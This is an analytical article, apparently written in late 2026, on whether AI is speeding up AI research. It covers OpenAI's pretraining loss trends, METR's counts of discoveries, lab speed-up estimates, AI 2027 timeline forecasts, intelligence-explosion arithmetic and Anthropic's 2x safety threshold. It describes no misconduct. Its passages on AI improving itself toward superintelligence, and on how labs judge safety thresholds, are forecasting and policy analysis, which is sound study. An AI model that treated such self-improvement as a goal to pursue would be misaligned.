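The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the newest of the three gave it 47%. (These are geometric averages.)

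In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, plotted against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes from the record that labs can still improve base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only. That seems clear, but it doesn't tell us how much AI contributed to the improvements.

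### Why seven times is not the multiplier

The loss isn't proportional to research progress. Under the usual scaling laws, a model's loss approaches a floor as effective compute grows, so each equal reduction in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute than the last. If the floor were 0.5 and the part above it shrank in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of −0.1, going from 0.9 to 0.8 would take about 18 times as much effective compute, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take a further 58-fold increase. The floor and exponent are invented, but they illustrate why Cotra and Denain say that standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. If those laws hold, the growth of effective compute behind OpenAI's base models must have sped up by more than seven times.

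But some or all of that growth could have come from bigger training runs. Outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each model to separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and believes that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from compute efficiency. If that is true of OpenAI's pretraining, much of the faster fall is algorithmic progress, but people rather than AI could still have made the discoveries.

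The sevenfold ratio is also large partly because the baseline was very slow. At 0.022 a year, the fitted line falls by about 0.07 from late 2022 to early 2026, less than the 0.08 difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On average, then, OpenAI's base models can hardly have improved on this measure between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes how labs turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models during this period. According to OpenAI, reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the record misses the main advance of those years.

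Advances outside pretraining also matter a great deal in other companies' models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other training data, which makes OpenAI's choice of code a little less worrying. Ivanov isn't sure the finding carries over to closed models.

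As a rough illustration, if pretraining had supplied half of a lab's earlier progress and its contribution became seven times as large while everything else went on as before, overall progress would be 4 times as fast. Pretraining probably supplied less than half of OpenAI's progress, since its base models had been improving so slowly. If it supplied a fifth, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast. Both figures depend on the assumption that capability rises linearly as loss falls, so neither is an estimate for OpenAI.

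The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. The faster trend begins in February 2026, and a base model takes many months to research and train, so people must have chosen most of the first models' methods in 2025. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its staff worked, so the agents are more likely to have helped with the models from later in the year. Pachocki also writes that an AI-driven "avalanche" of pretraining advances, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that AI had not already caused most of the 2026 improvement.

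### Discoveries outside the labs

If AI has made research much faster, other fields with access to it should also be discovering more. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They collected public counts and records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and checked whether the trends had changed slope around January 2026. They focused mainly on the total rate of discovery, which includes discoveries where AI's help went unmentioned but also increases with other causes. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

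Security showed the sharpest change. The last column of this table scales the 2026 counts up to a full year:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Share of 2026 total marked as AI finds | Annual rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (June 24) | 42% | 8.3x |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (August 5) | At least 46% | 10.9x |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (August 4) | 11% | 2.8x |
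| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (August 11) | 1.3% | 2.5x |

The number of vulnerability reports can grow faster than the number of important discoveries. Severe vulnerabilities generally increased less than minor ones. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all disclosed vulnerabilities, although attackers may not exploit a vulnerability until months or years after its disclosure.

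Mathematics had probably sped up as well. Monthly preprints in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. Both signs are imperfect, since a preprint may contain little of value and only a few problems on such lists are solved each year. The rate of solutions to Paul Erdős's problems, a much longer list, had already risen in 2024, and METR can't explain why.

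### Why public algorithms did not speed up

The third group is most directly relevant to the progress multiplier, because a lab's algorithmic progress consists largely of making programs more efficient. Cunningham and Rush tracked seven series, and none showed a clear change of slope like the one in security.

The public example closest to frontier research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Only five of the improvements were attributed to AI, and they made up a fairly small part of the total. Progress was slow in early 2025 and became regular that September, so unreported help from AI may have contributed. In a similar contest with an image classifier, an AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record time by about 23%, not an unusually large improvement for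 that contest.

The other five series would not necessarily have shown a speed-up by August. The developer of Gurobi, a commercial program for optimization problems such as scheduling, reports the program's gains once a year and had not yet published a 2026 figure. The record in a contest to compress part of Wikipedia had stood since October 2023. The best bound on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size had improved by only 0.0024 since 2010. The chess program Stockfish is a better test, because volunteers measure every new version. It kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and the one change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

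Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. They suggest four reasons fields might differ: how much people spend on AI, how hard the problems are for AI, how much people disclose, and how good the data are.

None of these explanations fits all seven series. AI companies have good reason to keep a better training method secret, but little reason to hide a better chess program. Low spending may explain the Stockfish result, but security has attracted large sums, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Low spending also doesn't explain the nanoGPT speedrun very well, because people had spent a great many tokens on it with little to show, according to the AI researcher Jerry Tworek. Years of competition may have already used up the speedrun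 improvements within AI's reach. Labs also have an advantage over the public, because Anthropic deliberately limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with developing frontier models.

Later results change part of this picture by making it hard to doubt that mathematics has accelerated. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on three of the lists METR used, followed in November.

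The October papers included new algorithms. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes ways to multiply integers and compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the size of the input. So the lack of acceleration METR saw in August no longer holds for the theory of algorithms. But these results concern how the number of steps grows as inputs become very large, so they may not make any program faster at the sizes people use. They also aren't methods for training language models. They therefore don't settle whether practical optimization has sped up since August.

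They do make METR's point about disclosure more plausible. A public count would have missed all 722 until OpenAI posted the manuscripts. A lab could also be holding back better training methods and have much stronger reasons never to publish them.

### Why the labs' figures differ

The three companies' results are not three readings of the same quantity:

| Company | Result | What it measures | Compared with | AI's part |
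|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 2x as fast | Overall capability, mostly on well-specified tasks | March 2024 to October 2025 | About 80% of the gain, by METR's guess |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | Overall capability on an internal index | Its own earlier trend | Some tasks automated, with people still involved |
| OpenAI | Loss falling 7x as fast | Prediction of OpenAI's own code by base models | 2022 to early 2026 | No estimate |

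The choice of measure alone can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Three of Epoch AI's four measures showed an acceleration when reasoning models arrived, but the fourth, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, did not. That test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Similarly, if Google DeepMind built an index around different skills from those in Anthropic's index, the two could have different slopes even if both companies' models improved in the same way.

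Each lab's earlier rate of progress matters just as much. Anthropic progressed fairly slowly before October 2025, and OpenAI's base models had barely improved, so both had a low rate to beat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the industry for a time after its release in November 2025, which suggests that Google's earlier rate was harder to beat.

AI may also have actually helped Google less than it helped OpenAI and Anthropic. Google fell behind them in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if it kept its old pace while they sped up. If its researchers relied on Gemini, they probably had weaker assistants than their rivals during those months, although Google's internal models were ahead of its public ones. Google's catch-up in the autumn doesn't contradict this, since it attributed Argon mainly to resources. The companies' figures on AI use can't test the idea, because one company counts code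 changes that involved a person, another counts lines written by AI, and the third counts hours of agent runtime.

Outsiders have seen different parts of each company. Google DeepMind assessed itself, while METR examined Anthropic from inside but could not publish most of what it found informative. OpenAI released measurements, and Kokotajlo thanked it for doing more than Anthropic had. Converting those measurements into a rate of algorithmic progress would still require the training compute behind each model.

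## What forecasts and safety thresholds infer from the multiplier

Forecasters use the multiplier to estimate when the remaining research will be finished. Anthropic uses a related figure, the speed-up in overall progress, to decide whether it has met one of its safety thresholds. In the week after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, the *AI 2027* group moved its forecasts earlier and Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

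### Dividing human years by the multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder to its superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder could already do the whole job. Otherwise, they thought people might need about two years if the AI lacked only suitable practice environments, and about five if those environments took much more compute or the missing skills required new science. They settled on a median of four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

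Next they divide by the multiplier, which is 5 at the start of this step and 25 at the end. Suppose it rises by the same proportion with each year of human-only progress:

| Year of human-only progress | Multiplier | Calendar time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 7.5 | 60 days |
| Second | 7.5 to 11.2 | 40 days |
| Third | 11.2 to 16.7 | 27 days |
| Fourth | 16.7 to 25 | 18 days |
| All four | 5 to 25 | 145 days |

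So four years of human work take about 0.4 years. For H human-only years and a multiplier that rises from M₀ to M₁, the formula is:

calendar time = H × (1/M₀ − 1/M₁) ÷ ln(M₁/M₀)

If the multiplier instead grows by the same proportion every day, the step takes about 0.3 years. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation, the step takes a median of 0.3 years, with no time in 15% of runs and more than 0.95 years in 10%.

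The first year of progress takes more than three times as long as the last, so the starting multiplier matters most. The overlap between Kokotajlo and Lifland's factors suggests that a superhuman coder might speed up progress by a factor of only 2.6. In that case, the whole step would take about 0.6 years.

By the same formula, their later steps, which would take 19 and 95 years with humans alone, take about 0.3 and 0.16 years. The three steps add up to roughly ten months, close to their median of a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence. But their 80% range for the 19-year step runs from 2.3 to 380 human-only years. At the top of that range, the step alone would take about six years, even with a multiplier that rises from 25 to 250.

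### Calculating the multiplier instead of guessing it

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method. The old simulation took a guessed multiplier for each milestone and filled in the values between them. The new model calculates AI's effect at every moment from coding labor, experiment compute and the AI systems' research taste. In its three stages, AI takes over coding, then matches the best researchers' taste, then improves itself without people. The forecasters run it many times with different assumptions about how these inputs combine and how fast ideas run out.

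The new approach made them less confident that the last stages would go quickly. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year after coding was fully automated.

The model originally estimated the date of the first stage by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a length that would indicate full automation of coding. Nobody knows what that length is, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives, AI revenue and coding uplift, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They prefer coding uplift, and estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. For example, if engineers' uplift rose from 1.5x to 2x in six months, the excess over 1 would have doubled from 0.5 to 1, and the same trend would give 3x after another six months.

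In 2026, their forecasts shifted to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), partly because of faster growth in time horizons and the performance of Claude Opus 4.6.

The latest revision, on November 10, was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. (They now define it as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.)

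They reached this view with several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far AI automates Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
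| Keep only the model runs that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

The rows aren't independent, because most depend on data from Anthropic, including staff reports that may be too high. The last row is also based on a small and unusual fraction of the model's runs. In the typical run that reached 1.7x, AI had the research taste of a median lab researcher by September 2026. The evidence for that is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at designing experiments on fixed, quickly scored problems, but people still chose the research priorities at OpenAI. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted date moved later.

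### Ahead of *AI 2027* or behind it

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, they had raised this estimate to about 75%. In November, the AI Futures Project estimated that the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. AI could be ahead on the speed-up while behind on capability, because the speed-up is about a lab's current pace, whereas capability reflects all its progress so far.

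The figures in *AI 2027* are progress multipliers, so METR's 2x isn't directly comparable with them. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as it would be without AI. By January 2027, the multiplier is 2 with the company's established AI system and 3 with a new one. If algorithmic progress accounts for half of overall progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, these multipliers make overall progress 1.25, 1.5 and 2 times as fast.

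By the same conversion, Anthropic's 1.7x corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4, which OpenBrain reaches around the turn of the year. That implies a lead of two or three months at most. A five-month lead fits better with a multiplier of 3 or more, which is possible if Anthropic has already used up many of the easy ideas.

Earlier in the year, estimates were below the scenario's 1.5x. Greenblatt's April estimate for Mythos Preview implied a multiplier of 1.27x, and the 15–20% speed-up Amodei mentioned in February was lower still. The autumn lead over the scenario is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the gain, the multiplier is about 1.5, the same as OpenBrain's in early 2026. At the high end, it is about 4.2. Google DeepMind's steady trend doesn't count against the scenario, because the scenario describes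 only the leading company.

### Why a doubling might compound

Cotra argues that the speedup will grow beyond 2x. If Anthropic's researchers can now do in a month what used to take a year, later models should shorten that time further. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

A hypothetical example shows how a doubling could lead to such a short forecast. Suppose AI now advances at twice its old pace, and its speed doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old pace. The first year's worth takes 6 months, the next takes 3, the next 1.5, and so on. The total never exceeds 12 months, no matter how many years' worth of progress it includes.

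The result depends heavily on how much each step speeds up the next:

| Increase in speed after each old-pace year of progress | Limit on total time |
|---|---|
| 2x | 1 year |
| 1.4x | 1.75 years |
| 1.1x | 5.5 years |
| None | No limit |

METR's figures suggest a result closer to the second row. Anthropic made about two old-pace years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, and its pace roughly doubled, which is a factor of about 1.4 per old-pace year. Some of that increase came from causes other than AI. No lab can reach infinite speed, so in every row except the last, something must slow the acceleration before the limit. The key question is whether that happens before or after AI far surpasses people.

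The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also shortened his forecast. He used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of his argument rests on how quickly AI has improved in subjects where a computer can check the answers, but a computer can check only some of the answers in AI research.

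### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on the returns to software research, which Eth and Davidson (2025) describe with a number called r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* This number is how many times AI's research ability doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles.

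Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and doubling its ability doubles the research it does each month. To double its ability, AI must multiply cumulative research effort by 2^(1/r). If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but AI also works twice as fast, so both doublings take the same time. If r is above 1, the extra speed more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

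The following figures assume that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for five doublings (32x the ability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 15.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19x | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 1x | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89x | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.71x | 1.4 years |

An r slightly below 1 can still bring large changes within a few years, and an r slightly above 1 doesn't bring dramatic change right away. The difference between the two cases grows with every doubling.

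When research effort grows steadily, r equals the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 1. The faster estimate of algorithmic progress that they cite would raise it to about 2.1, so the data are too imprecise to show whether r is above or below 1.

An r above 1 may not be enough for progress to accelerate, because experiments also need compute. If extra labor counts only to the power of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's rule, doubling AI's ability multiplies research input by only 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.8, unless better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, which they often do. Eth and Davidson consider another possible limit, the time it takes to train each new system. A lab whose training runs take three months can't release a properly trained successor every week, however good its AI researchers are.

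### Naam's case against an explosion

The technologist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, even if AI did the research without people. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but not to leap to superintelligence.

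Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that ideas get harder to find. Labs have kept up their pace by spending exponentially more, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. A lab could then use AI heavily and still progress no faster than before, which is roughly what Google DeepMind reported in October.

His estimate is pessimistic compared with others. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each point of capability brings a gain of 5% to 9%, but the loop needs about 15%, so it falls short by a factor of about 1.7 to 3. The gains in research taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured could close most or all of the gap, but only if AI directed every experiment.

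In his late September essay, Naam gave the lack of visible runaway acceleration as one of his reasons. METR's assessment in November weakened that reason, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But one faster year doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because a company can double its pace with help from AI and growing experiment compute and still slow down if it stops adding chips.

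Naam replied with data from inside the labs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI's time horizon in real work, meaning the length of task it completes 80% of the time, with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks. Horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than either method predicts.

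This is a serious problem for anyone who predicts when full automation will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, as the AI Futures Project originally did. It is weaker evidence about the present multiplier, because an AI system that can't finish a week-long project can still set up twenty short experiments that a researcher would otherwise have skipped.

Noah Smith, who published Naam's first essay on his blog, is agnostic about the argument. He doubts it matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an intelligence explosion. But the timescale matters to a lab's safety staff, who would have more time to test models and fix the problems they find if the change took ten years instead of one.

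### A forecast from 2025

Before most of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with very accurate records on general questions, how likely a threefold acceleration was. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after initial training were the most likely source of a threefold acceleration.

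The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18% when they were told to imagine AI that outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects. The specialists' median barely moved, to 20.5%. Imagining high scores on day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

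The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in one year, the median probability was below 0.5% among superforecasters and above 18% among specialists. These medians are fragile because there were so few participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

METR's 2x at Anthropic can't be compared directly with the 3x in the question, because the two figures have different baselines. METR's baseline falls after the industry-wide speed-up of April 2024, which Epoch AI put at 1.9x. Multiplying that by METR's 1.4x or 1.9x gives a pace 2.7 to 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. This estimate is rough, because it combines an industry trend with one company's and treats points on an index as effective compute. Still, Anthropic may be close to a pace that these forecasters thought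 unlikely. The question resolves as a yes only if progress stays that fast for two years, starting no later than January 2027.

### Anthropic's 2x threshold

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. According to Cotra, the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

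In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report put the speed-up below 2x, but according to Brinsa, the private version said it might be higher. One indicator implied 1.97x, which is indistinguishable from 2x given this much uncertainty. The threshold is meant as an early warning. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed it, but still agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

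#### The choice of baseline

Anthropic's AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. That is double any earlier rate up to 14.5 points a year. METR's estimate of the earlier rate is about 15, so half a point a year in the baseline is enough to change the answer. Other reasonable comparisons give quite different results:

| Anthropic's present pace compared with | Speed-up in overall progress |
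|---|---|
| Its average from March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9x |
| The same period, with all developers' models included | 1.4x |
| A faster early stretch of 20 points a year (hypothetical) | 1.45x |
| The pace it would manage today without AI | 1.6x |

METR's main baseline is an average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. That rate can't be lower than the average over the same period and may well be higher, since Anthropic's average includes a slow stretch. A company that measures itself against its fastest earlier period will cross the threshold later than one that uses the average. But if Anthropic measured from before reasoning models arrived, it would probably have crossed the threshold sooner.

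The last row uses METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the gain. If other causes alone would have made progress 1.18 times as fast as before, AI accounts for a further factor of 1.6. That factor compares progress with how fast the work would go without AI, which is how Benzinga described the August statement. The policy instead compares the company's progress with its own past and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic could therefore meet the policy's condition even if AI itself contributed less than 2x.

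#### Meeting the threshold in advance

Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On November 10, the company amended its stock market filing to say that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

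A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's statement concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. The policy covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so the company could make its decision without first settling whether the measured speed-up was 1.9x or 2x. But outsiders can't check the expectations behind that decision.
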